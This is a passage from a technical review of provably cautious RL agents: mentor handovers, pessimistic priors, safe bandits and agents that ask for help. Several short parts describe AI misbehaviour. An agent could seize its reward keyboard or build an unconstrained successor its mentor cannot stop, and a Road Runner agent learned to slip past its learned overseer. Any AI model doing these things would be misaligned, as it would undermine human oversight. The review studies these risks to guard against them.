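where w is the true model's starting weight and c is the impostor's weight as a fraction of w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. The designer can relax this by letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period, which usually raises the weight of the true model.

The theorem holds even if nobody has described the event to the agent or thought of it, and even if the mentor would not recognise it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who watches an agent and steps in may miss a dangerous sequence of actions, even one so complicated that the supervisor would never have carried it out. Their theorem requires only that the mentor would never carry out such a sequence.

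The pessimistic agent can learn to do better than its mentor. For example, if choosing heads earns a reward of 1, choosing tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that pessimism discourages an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number somebody enters, and in another it reflects the operator's satisfaction. Both models fit the past equally well. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which is right, while the pessimistic agent evaluates this plan using the second model, which predicts little reward for it.

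### A reward range with room for disaster

Cohen and Hutter's safety bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but their performance guarantee holds only in the limit and gives no rate. Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gives a rate and replaces the worst-case rule with ordinary expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent has to give such a reward some probability but never has to receive it.

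Take L = 999 and a familiar plan that reliably earns 0.9 per round. A novel scheme promises 1 per round, but the agent's models leave a probability q that it leads to −999 in every round from then on. Its expected value is

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−999) = 1 − 1,000q

| Probability of disaster (q) | Value if a disaster pays 0 | Value if a disaster pays −999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0 |
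| 0.2% | 0.998 | −1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | −9 |

If a disaster paid 0, the agent would try the scheme at any probability of disaster below 10%. With L = 999, it must be more than 99.99% sure that the scheme is harmless before trying it. Golden handcuffs are benefits that make an employee reluctant to leave a job. Steady high reward similarly makes the agent reluctant to try something new, because it has little to gain and much to lose.

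### Two reasons to hand over

The agent hands control to a mentor when the best plan it can find has a value of −1 or less. Real rewards are never negative, so a value this low can only come from models that predict −L. In the table, the agent hands over control if every available plan has at least a 0.2% chance of disaster.

These alarms are limited in number. Each time the agent's models predict a negative reward and none arrives, the models responsible lose weight. On average, the agent has at most

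L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

rounds with such an alarm, where w is again the starting weight of the true model. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 1%, that is about 460,000 rounds in total, however long the run.

The agent also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) in round t, which is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round 1,000,000. It picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for a stretch of rounds. These stretches slowly get longer over time. Without them, an agent wary of everything new might never learn that a mentor's strategy earns more reward than its own.

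The exponent of 1/3 balances two losses. If the rate were t^(−a), the mentors' episodes would take up about T^(1−a) rounds, and the agent's errors about what the mentors could achieve would add up to about T^(2a). Both are T^(2/3) when a = 1/3. The loss of the simple slot-machine method, which tries each action N times and then commits, also has an exponent of 2/3, for a similar reason.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on the expected number of rounds in which the agent's expected future reward falls short of the best mentor's by more than a small margin ε. After T rounds, this number grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero. Ignoring constants and the extra ε in the exponent, the bound is 10,000 rounds in a million and a million rounds in a billion.

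The constants are very large, however. Shortfalls are at most 1, so a bound on their average square is uninformative when it exceeds 1. One term in the bound is 6(L + 1)²/T^(1/3), and with L = 999 this term alone exceeds 1 until T reaches about 2 × 10^20.

The mentors' workload also falls slowly. With γ = 0.99, a random episode in round 1,000,000 lasts about 230 rounds, and the agent acts for about 100 rounds between episodes, so mentors are in charge roughly 70% of the time. In round 1,000,000,000 they are still in charge about 26% of the time.

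### Only a mentor can set a precedent

The safety theorem covers every event that a computer program can detect from the history so far. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event. Ebtekar and Cohen use a *universal* prior, which gives weight to every computable world and halves that weight for each extra bit in the program that describes the world. These worlds include impostors like those of Cohen and Hutter, except that they give a reward of −L after the event instead of zero. A simple event needs only a short addition to the program for the true world, so its impostor has substantial weight.

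If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that depends on the programming language, the impostor's weight lowers the value of any action that would trigger the event to −1 or less. The agent acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never triggers the event before a mentor has done so. This guarantee always holds, unlike Cohen and Hutter's, which holds with high probability.

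A larger L also requires more precedents. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for an event, the first 36 occurrences must all come from mentors.

The required L doubles with every bit, so L = 999 covers only events for which K + C is at most 9, and C alone may exceed 9. A program of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, needs an L of more than 10^30 even if C is zero. The term 6(L + 1)²/T^(1/3) then exceeds 1 for more than 10^182 rounds. So the theorems do not show that one practical setting of L gives both useful safety and useful performance. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to find out how well the two can be combined. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent might do much better than they guarantee.

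The agent is also cautious about events that are new but not harmful. The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so if no mentor can achieve some superhuman result, the agent may not achieve it either. With a large L, the agent even hands control to a mentor when the length of its history reaches a number with a very short description, such as a large power of two, because this is a simple event that has never happened before.

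### What the guarantees require

In return for these restrictions, the designer can drop most assumptions about the environment. The proofs by Cohen and Hutter and by Ebtekar and Cohen don't require a list of features or the assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes, and they allow the world to change over time. They do require that the true world be among the agent's models. With a universal prior, those models include every world that a computer could simulate, so this assumption is much weaker than Kosoy's finite list of models.

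No computer can run an agent with such a prior, because the prior's weights depend on which programs eventually produce an output, and no algorithm can determine that in general. Cohen and Hutter limit their models to programs that run within a set time, but finding the best worst-case plan remains intractable for any rich set of models. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate universal prediction well enough to build on. However, their proofs do not cover approximations, and an approximate model could easily leave out the impostors, which have little weight and never improve a prediction.

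A universal prior also depends on the choice of programming language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent expects zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. An ordinary Bayesian agent with this prior may never learn to act well. Random handovers partly fix this because they happen at the same rate whatever the prior, so the agent sees the rewards other policies get. But if a poor choice of language gives the true world a tiny starting weight, the limits on regret and on false alarms become much looser.

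Only Kosoy compares the agent with a policy that starts in round 1. The others compare it with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current state, so if the agent has wrecked its car, the mentor starts with a wrecked car too. Plaut and colleagues object that a ruined learner then counts as a success. Their objection applies fully to Mentee, but Cohen and Hutter answer much of it with separate safety theorems, as do Ebtekar and Cohen.

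The guarantees in those theorems depend on how good the mentors are. A mentor who deletes one file sets a precedent for deleting files. The agent may still treat deleting a file's only copy as unprecedented, but describing this narrower event takes a longer program, which requires a larger L. Mentors must also be ready to take over immediately in situations they did not choose. For example, a pilot who would never stall an aircraft may receive the controls during a steep climb.

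Handing control to a mentor may not stop the harm. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent could build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

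## Proofs about learning cautiously with no mentor

Plaut and colleagues suggest that a learner without a mentor might still become careful by learning from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has recovered from serious food poisoning takes more care with food. Liaw and Plaut prove a guarantee for a similar learner, which risks mistakes in fairly familiar situations, where they are tolerable, and does nothing in very unfamiliar ones.

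### Distance as a limit on loss

Each input x is a list of n numbers and is drawn independently from one unknown distribution. If the learner abstains, it gets a reward of 0 and learns nothing. If it commits, it gets a reward of r(x), which is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The learner sees this reward with random noise added.

The origin, where every feature is zero, represents the most familiar situation, and the distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing at the origin has a positive reward, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Together these assumptions imply that

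r(x) > −L · ‖x‖

If L is 1, committing can lose at most 5 at a distance of 5 and at most 5,000 at a distance of 5,000. Before acting, the learner can therefore calculate the most it could lose by committing, but not whether committing would be a mistake.

### Why the learner needs caution

Bandit algorithms usually begin by trying every option. Liaw and Plaut show that this can be ruinous when inputs have *heavy tails*, meaning extreme values are fairly common. An example is the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so thick that the average distance from the centre is infinite. Half of its draws lie within 1 of the centre, but about one in 1,600 lies more than 1,000 away.

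The proof takes r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. A learner that always commits in round 1 earns L‖x‖ − 1 less than it would by abstaining, so its expected regret is at least

L · E‖x‖ − 1

where E‖x‖ is the average distance. If that average is infinite, so is the expected regret. With Cauchy inputs and L = 1, distances from 10 to 100 add about 1.5 to the expected loss, distances from 100 to 1,000 add another 1.5, and so on without end. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first does not help, because the learner knows no more afterwards. Nor does committing with a probability of only 1%, since 1% of an infinite loss is still infinite.

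The expected regret from that first commit is infinite only because distances have no upper limit. If the encoding capped them at a million, the expected regret would be about 9. A rare run could still lose nearly a million in one round, so the average would be a poor measure of the risk.

### Why caution is not always enough

Suppose instead that every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is also the number of rounds. In one possible world, the reward for committing is always 1. In another, it is 1 − L‖x‖, which equals 1 − LT for these inputs. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner cannot tell the worlds apart until it commits, so the probability p that it ever commits is the same in both.

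In the bad world, the first commit loses LT − 1, so the expected regret is at least p(LT − 1). In the good world, a learner that never commits forgoes T, so the expected regret is at least (1 − p)T. The average over the two worlds is at least

½ · [p(LT − 1) + (1 − p)T] ≥ ½ · min(LT − 1, T)

because a weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. The right-hand side grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the learner loses about 5,000 or more in one of the two worlds.

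The result depends on how far away the inputs are. At distance T, a single test can lose as much as abstaining for the whole run. If the inputs in this example were at distance 100 instead, one test would lose at most 99 and would show the learner which world it was in for the remaining rounds. Testing can therefore be worth the risk at distances far below T.

### A ball of affordable mistakes

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin, where T is the number of rounds. It divides this trusted region into cubes, or bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of features. With one feature and 500,000 rounds, the radius is 13.1 and the bins are 0.0126 wide, so there are about 2,080 bins.

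If an input falls outside the trusted region, the learner abstains. If it falls inside, the learner calculates a favourable estimate of the reward in that bin:

average reward seen in the bin + √(2σ² ln(2T⁴) / k) + L√n · w

k is the number of times the learner has committed in the bin, and σ measures the noise. The second term allows for bad luck in the rewards seen so far, and its constant is the usual one for Gaussian noise. The third allows for differences within the bin. If even this favourable estimate is negative, the learner abstains. Otherwise it commits and updates the average. Once the estimate is negative, it stays negative, because the learner gets no new evidence from a bin where it abstains.

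The learner is thus pessimistic outside the ball and optimistic inside it, and all of its caution comes from the radius. An untested bin has an infinite estimate, so the learner always commits the first time it visits one, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would.

Optimism is acceptable inside the ball because no single commit there can lose more than about L ln T, which is 13.1 for L = 1 and 500,000 rounds. The learner also identifies the worst bins fastest. The table below shows four bins in a run of that length, with Cauchy inputs, a reward of 1 − |x| and noise of variance 1. It assumes that the average reward the learner sees in each bin equals the true average.

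| Distance of bin | Average reward | Inputs in the bin | Commits needed to rule it out | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | −0.05 | 954 | 76,000 | 48 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 617 | 448 | 224 |
| 4 | −3 | 118 | 12 | 36 |
| 11 | −10 | 16 | 2 | 20 |

At a distance of 11, each commit loses 10, but the learner needs only two commits to rule out the bin. At a distance of 1.05, it never gathers enough evidence to stop committing, but each commit loses very little.

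The ball also limits the loss when the learner's estimates are wrong. Liaw and Plaut prove that all the estimates stay within their margins with probability at least 1 − 1/T. If they don't, the learner may lose up to about L ln T in each of T rounds, but the chance of this is at most 1/T, so it adds only about L ln T to the total expected loss.

### What the guarantee is worth

Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of the order of

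(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

The first part covers mistakes inside the ball. Smaller bins let the learner separate good inputs from bad ones more precisely, but leave it more bins to test. Ignoring logarithms, there are about 1/w^n bins, and the learner loses at most about 1/w ruling out each bad one, for a total of 1/w^(n+1). In bins with rewards too close to zero to rule out, it loses about w per round, or wT over the run. The two totals are equal when w = T^(−1/(n+2)), and each is then T^((n+1)/(n+2)). The powers of ln T come from the size of the ball and the margins for noise.

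The second part covers abstentions outside the ball. Each loses at most 1 in reward, and their expected number is T times the chance that an input falls outside. For any fixed distribution, this chance goes to zero as the ball grows, so the total regret is sublinear. If every input lies at distance T, the chance is 1 and the bound is linear, as the impossibility proof requires.

Ignoring constants, the first part of the bound exceeds T until about 24 million rounds, even with one feature. A learner that always abstains never loses more than T, so in shorter runs the theorem guarantees nothing better than always abstaining. The first part falls to 10% of T only at about 350 billion rounds. With two features, it stays above T until about 10^20 rounds because of the curse of dimensionality.

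The algorithm itself also performs worse as features are added. With two features and 500,000 rounds, the ball contains about 382,000 bins, and the learner commits the first time it visits each one. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the method ignores what a commit reveals about neighbouring bins. For example, if L is 1 and a bin's average reward is −3, the reward must also be negative in every bin within a distance of almost 3, but the learner tests each of these bins separately.

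### The price of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Caution loses the most reward when the existing policy works everywhere. If committing would always have given a reward of 1, the learner loses 1 each time an input falls outside the ball, and never finds out that it could have acted safely. The table shows this loss for standard Cauchy inputs with one feature.

| Rounds (T) | Radius of the ball | Inputs outside | Reward forgone |
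|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.2% | 92 |
| 500,000 | 13.1 | 4.8% | 24,000 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 3.1% | 31 million |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 2.3% | 23 billion |

The share falls very slowly, because doubling the radius requires squaring the number of rounds. Reducing it to 1% would take more than 10^27 rounds. Gaussian inputs with a variance of 5 barely affect the learner by comparison, since the expected number outside the ball in 500,000 rounds is about 0.002.

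For inputs known to have heavy tails, Liaw and Plaut suggest changing the radius to T^c for some small c. For Cauchy inputs with one feature, c = 1/6 would reduce regret from order T/ln T to T^(5/6) (ignoring logarithms). This helps only in very long runs. At 500,000 rounds, T^(1/6) is 8.9, so the ball would be smaller than before and the learner would abstain more often.

### Simulations in four settings

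Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on inputs with one feature, in runs of up to 500,000 rounds. They combined two input distributions, the standard Cauchy and a Gaussian with variance 5, with two reward functions. The first function gives a reward of 1 for committing on any input x. The second gives 1 − |x|, so the learner should commit only when x is within 1 of zero. They ran every method with ten random seeds.

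The three baselines were a strategy that always commits, one that always abstains, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that divides the inputs into bins and explores each one regardless of its distance. The table gives the two fixed strategies' expected losses over 500,000 rounds, calculated from the set-up, and describes how the two learning algorithms performed.

| Inputs | Reward for committing | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Cautious algorithm |
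|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | did well | did well |
| Cauchy | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | did well | did well |
| Gaussian | 1 − \|x\| | 480,000 | 88,000 | did well | did well |
| Cauchy | 1 − \|x\| | infinite | 140,000 | did very badly | did well |

Caution was decisive only in the last setting, where extreme inputs were common and committing on them was harmful. A run of 500,000 Cauchy draws has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one that lies more than 300,000 from the origin. Committing on that single input loses more than twice as much as abstaining on every input in the run. Gaussian inputs are practically never that extreme, so Lipschitz UCB1 could explore freely.

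The cautious algorithm ruled out many bins early and few later. Its abstention rate then settled at a level that depended on how often inputs fell outside the ball. It did much better than the theorem guarantees, since the bound is about 1.1 million at 500,000 rounds even without constants. However, the rewards satisfied every assumption of the proof, and Liaw and Plaut present the simulations as illustrations rather than a rigorous test. They wanted to include another risk-sensitive algorithm but found none that allowed a fair comparison.

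### Learning from a safe baseline

An older approach also does without a mentor, but gives the learner a default action that earns a good reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If the current version earns μ₀ per round on average and the permitted loss is a fraction α, the company's total reward after t rounds must be at least

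(1 − α) · μ₀ · t

The learner treats any surplus above this floor as a budget for experiments. If μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, each round with the default adds 0.05 to the budget. In the worst case, a new version earns nothing and one trial of it uses up 0.45, which takes nine rounds with the default to build up. In each round, the learner picks the option that looks most promising and tries it only if a low estimate of the remaining budget is still positive.

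With K alternatives and T rounds, regret is at most of the order of √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithms. For K = 4 and T = 10,000, the first term, the usual loss from learning, is about 200, and the second, which the constraint adds, is about 80. A simpler method that saves up the whole budget before exploring would lose about 4,000. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of their bound, apart from logarithms, and that having to learn μ₀ adds little regret.

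This method cannot solve Liaw and Plaut's problem, for two reasons. First, the learner would need to save for about 80,000 rounds before a trial that might lose 4,000, and if losses have no limit, no budget is large enough. Second, the learner's budget for experiments comes from surplus reward, and a safe default of doing nothing gives a reward of 0, so it never adds to that budget.

A limit on cumulative reward also lets the learner offset one terrible action with years of earlier gains, which may be tolerable when the reward is a company's revenue but not when it is a patient's health. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) therefore requires the expected reward to stay above a threshold in every round. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) meets a similar requirement by mixing a small amount of a random action into the baseline action, as one might slightly vary the dose of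 a drug. For example, if the baseline earns 1 and the learner may give up 10% of that, the random part can make up at most 5% of the mixture when it could earn as little as −1, and at most 0.01% when it could earn as little as −999. If losses were unlimited, the learner again could not explore at all.

These methods also require a lot of knowledge about the baseline. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) assumes that the learner knows the baseline action and its reward in every round. The learner still learns little about other actions from this, because baseline data may be informative only about similar actions, as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) avoids this problem with a random baseline that covers every option, but such a baseline would be unsafe if any option were fatal.

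*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests how much a safety constraint increases regret when the learner offers two items at a time and sees which one the user prefers. In one test, a conservative algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, while always using the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the conservative algorithm. In another, the constraint multiplied regret by 2.69, but the unconstrained algorithm was below the safety floor for about the first 190 rounds.

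### Constraints with known slack

Related work extends the idea to environments where actions change the learner's situation. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy's average total cost per episode must not exceed a limit τ. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts the learner with a policy whose average cost c₀ is below the limit. The difference τ − c₀ is the *slack*.

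Suppose the limit is 10 and the known policy costs 6. The learner repeats that policy until even a pessimistic estimate of its cost is below 8, halfway between the two. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most 10. With high probability, it never uses a policy that breaks the limit. Regret over K episodes is of order √K divided by the gap between the limit and the known policy's cost, so a known policy that cost 9.6 instead of 6 would make the bound ten times larger.

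*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) makes the same assumptions, arguing that real applications often have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that a learner working only from a fixed dataset needs some slack in the constraints to achieve zero violation.

Without a known safe policy, the guarantees are weaker. Liu and colleagues can then keep the total violation below a fixed amount, but they let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a stricter measure and assumes only that some unknown policy has slack. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines violations to an initial phase in which the learner searches for a safe policy. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online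 CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no policy has slack, violations and regret can still be held to √T growth, even if later safe episodes cannot cancel earlier violations. All these results suit settings where the learner can survive a violation.

Even a learner with zero violation can still have accidents, because the limit applies to a policy's average cost. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.001 per episode, a learner that never exceeds the limit may still crash ten times in 10,000 episodes. Each episode starts afresh, so a crash in one does not affect the next.

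Liaw and Plaut describe their approach as complementary. They replace a fixed limit on losses with a limit on how fast losses grow with distance, and their bound worsens when unfamiliar inputs are common rather than when slack is small. Their approach seems to fit better when engineers can describe a normal situation but nobody can specify a worst case.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The guarantee assumes that abstaining is harmless. If each abstention could lose 50, as it might when a car stops in a fast lane, the 24,000 abstentions in the Cauchy example could lose more than a million.

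The algorithm must also be given L, which the learner cannot measure safely, because finding out how steeply rewards fall far from the origin means committing there. The radius of the ball does not depend on L, so if the designer believes that L is 1 but it is really 100, a single commit inside the ball can lose 1,300 instead of 13. The algorithm also needs the amount of noise and the number of rounds, although the doubling trick removes that last requirement.

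Measuring unfamiliarity as distance from a single origin is another simplification. A driving system may have trained on motorways and car parks, which lie far apart in any reasonable encoding. A ball centred on one might exclude the other, while a ball centred between them might include situations the system never trained on.

The proof assumes independent inputs from a fixed distribution, but unfamiliar situations often arrive together. During the San Francisco blackout, one dark traffic signal made the next far more likely. If inputs suddenly moved outside the ball, the learner would abstain in every round until conditions returned to normal, however rare such inputs had been before. Liaw and Plaut leave drifting and dependent inputs to future work.

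Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, since a long enough run makes any given loss negligible on average. Their algorithm therefore accepts larger losses when it is set for a longer run. With L = 1, it accepts single losses of up to about 6.9 in a run of 1,000 rounds and 13.8 in a run of a million. If any loss above 10 would wreck the car, the ball keeps the car safe only in runs of up to about 22,000 rounds. The mentor algorithm of Plaut and colleagues instead asks for help at smaller distances when it is set for a longer run, because it is designed to reduce the total risk of catastrophe to zero. Liaw and Plaut prove only that average regret goes to zero. They suggest trap states as a better model of errors that remain irreparable however long the run.

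### Guarantees with and without a mentor

The table compares Liaw and Plaut's assumptions with those that Plaut and colleagues make for their result on earning reward in environments with traps.

| | With a mentor | Without a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | ask, and copy the mentor | abstain, for a reward of 0 |
| Prior knowledge | a class of policies that contains the mentor's | a policy that works at the origin; L; the amount of noise |
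| Feedback | the mentor's actions, never rewards | noisy rewards after committing |
| Unfamiliarity | distance from relevant past queries | distance from the origin |
| Effect of actions on later situations | yes, including traps | none |
| Largest loss in one round | 1 | unlimited |
| Reference for regret | the mentor, on its own trajectory | the better of committing and abstaining, in every round |
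| Main term of the regret bound | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((n+1)/(n+2)) |

A mentor removes the difficulty in the example where every input lies at distance T. With one feature, the only possible inputs are T and −T, so the learner could ask for the answer to each. Without a mentor, it must either risk a wrong answer or abstain on both inputs.

The exponent in the last row is lower without a mentor for any number of features. With one feature, it is 2/3 without a mentor and 3/4 with one. This doesn't show that the learner without a mentor does better, because the exponents measure losses in different problems. The learner with a mentor has to avoid traps and never sees a reward, while the learner without one faces no traps and gets direct evidence each time it commits. Their regret is also measured against different references.

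The exponent without a mentor also doesn't account for abstentions outside the ball. For Cauchy inputs, these add regret of order T/ln T, which eventually exceeds T^(3/4) and every other power of T with an exponent below 1. Heavy tails are also a problem for the learner with a mentor, but they affect the bound on its number of queries. That bound depends on the largest distance between two situations, which has an infinite expected value for Cauchy inputs.

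## Experiments with agents that ask for help in simulated worlds

The theorems on mentors assume a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is and a helper who always answers. Experimenters have to build the measure, and they usually simulate the helper by training a second program to act as the expert. Most of their agents play video games or control robot arms, where a failure ends the current attempt and the agent then starts a new one.

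### A human who blocks disastrous moves

In an early experiment, the human decided when to step in. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a person watching an agent learn three Atari games, which were slowed down so that the person could keep up. When the agent chose a disastrous move, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the person was replaced by the "Blocker", a neural network trained on the person's decisions.

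In Pong, the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

The scheme prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

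Oversight failed in Road Runner, where an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second. An early Blocker kept deaths low until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, a position unlike those in the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. After Saunders and colleagues corrected mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, the agent died once per 10,000 frames, compared with once per 200 frames without oversight.

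Penalizing the agent without blocking its actions did not work either, as it kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was apparently because its network forgot what it had learned earlier as it learned new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

The human time needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Collecting these examples takes longer with a safer agent. If the agent already avoided most catastrophes and attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, the total would be 110 days. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a similar division of labour for physical robots. A learned program decides when to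 intervene and when to return control, and a human remains as a backstop.

### Requests that come after the mistake

An agent that has to decide for itself when to ask for help must recognise when something is wrong. This is difficult under *goal misgeneralization*, where the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests for this with CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In testing, the coin can be anywhere, and agents often run past it to the end wall.

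In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help on 1,000 test levels. The helper was a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, which supplied the next move whenever the first agent asked. Plaut, who led the theoretical work on mentors, co-wrote the paper.

Five rules for when to ask for help used the agent's confidence in its next move. Under one, for example, the agent asked when even the most probable move had a low probability. The agent did better with each of the five rules than without help, and the rules worked about equally well. But the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came up to the coin.

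Trinh and colleagues then tried a familiarity detector called Deep SVDD. It learns a compact region that contains the training observations and scores new ones by their distance from the region's centre. When it was applied to the agent's internal representation of the scene, it did better than the confidence rules but only about as well as asking at random. Random asking probably did well because it spread requests over the whole level, so the helper could steer the agent before it passed the coin.

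To find out how much better a rule could do, they trained two asking policies directly on the test levels, with the helper present. The policy given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's representation probably leaves out the coin, because running right was enough to earn the reward in training. If so, no asking rule that relies on that representation alone can detect a misplaced coin.

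### No expert during training

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, is named after the problem of learning to "yield and request control". The agent has no access to the expert or the test tasks during training, so the designer must choose the rule for when to ask without using them.

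The designer therefore picks the threshold for asking that works best in trial runs on the training tasks. In these runs, a deliberately undertrained copy stands in for the agent, and the fully trained agent stands in for the expert. Each method's score is the reward it earns minus a penalty for every step the expert takes, combined over a range of penalties.

None of the 23 methods came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Methods tuned by rehearsal together won 14 of them, and asking at random, at a frequency also tuned by rehearsal, was among the strongest methods. Confidence rules clearly beat the Deep SVDD detector in 10 environments. In one maze with deadly lava, both the detector and a confidence rule came close to the best achievable score.

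Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks improved scores little in most environments, so the rehearsals were not the main weakness. Replacing the simple rules with a policy trained on the test tasks, with the expert present, brought large gains in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too crude a rule. The evidence against Deep SVDD is weaker than it looks from the count, because they ran it with default settings. In one sentence of their appendix, the agent also hands over when the anomaly score is low, the reverse of the main text. This may only be a wording error, but if the code did the same, we could learn nothing about familiarity from the comparison.

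### Asking when several actions remain plausible

A robot may also need help because its instructions are ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, in which a language model lists four possible next steps, adds a fifth option, "not listed here", and assigns each option a confidence. The robot then narrows the list, acts if exactly one option remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

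The shortlist comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes it contain the right option with a chosen probability 1 − ε, even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. The designer collects N scenarios with known right answers and calculates 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer for each. Let q be the k-th smallest of these numbers, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

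In a new scenario, the shortlist contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are 19 past scenarios and ε is 15%, so k is 20 × 0.85 = 17. The 17th smallest number belongs to the scenario with the third-lowest confidence in the right answer. If the three lowest confidences were 0.10, 0.18 and 0.25, the cut-off is 0.25. Someone then tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If its confidence is 0.50 for plastic and 0.35 for metal, both make the shortlist and the robot asks which one to use. With confidences of 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl makes the shortlist, so the robot puts it in without asking.

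The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 19, the model's confidence in its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The right option misses the shortlist only if that confidence is among the three lowest, which has a probability of 3/20, or 15%.

This guarantee is an average over scenarios. It does not limit how often the robot asks or the harm in the other 15%, when the robot may confidently choose the metal bowl. In tests with a real kitchen robot and a target of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials and completed 76% of tasks, compared with 51% without help. It asked in 67% of trials. With GPT-3.5, a less suitable model, planning success stayed at 87%, but the robot would have had to ask in 86% of trials.

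*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the assumption behind the counting argument is less plausible for sequences of actions, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues address this by treating a whole task as one scenario and scoring it by the lowest confidence assigned to the right option at any step. In a food-sorting test with a 75% target, the robot completed 74% of tasks but asked for help at least once in 92% of them. The new tasks must still come from the same source as the calibration tasks, so the guarantee does not hold in an unfamiliar kitchen.

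### Successors to KnowNo

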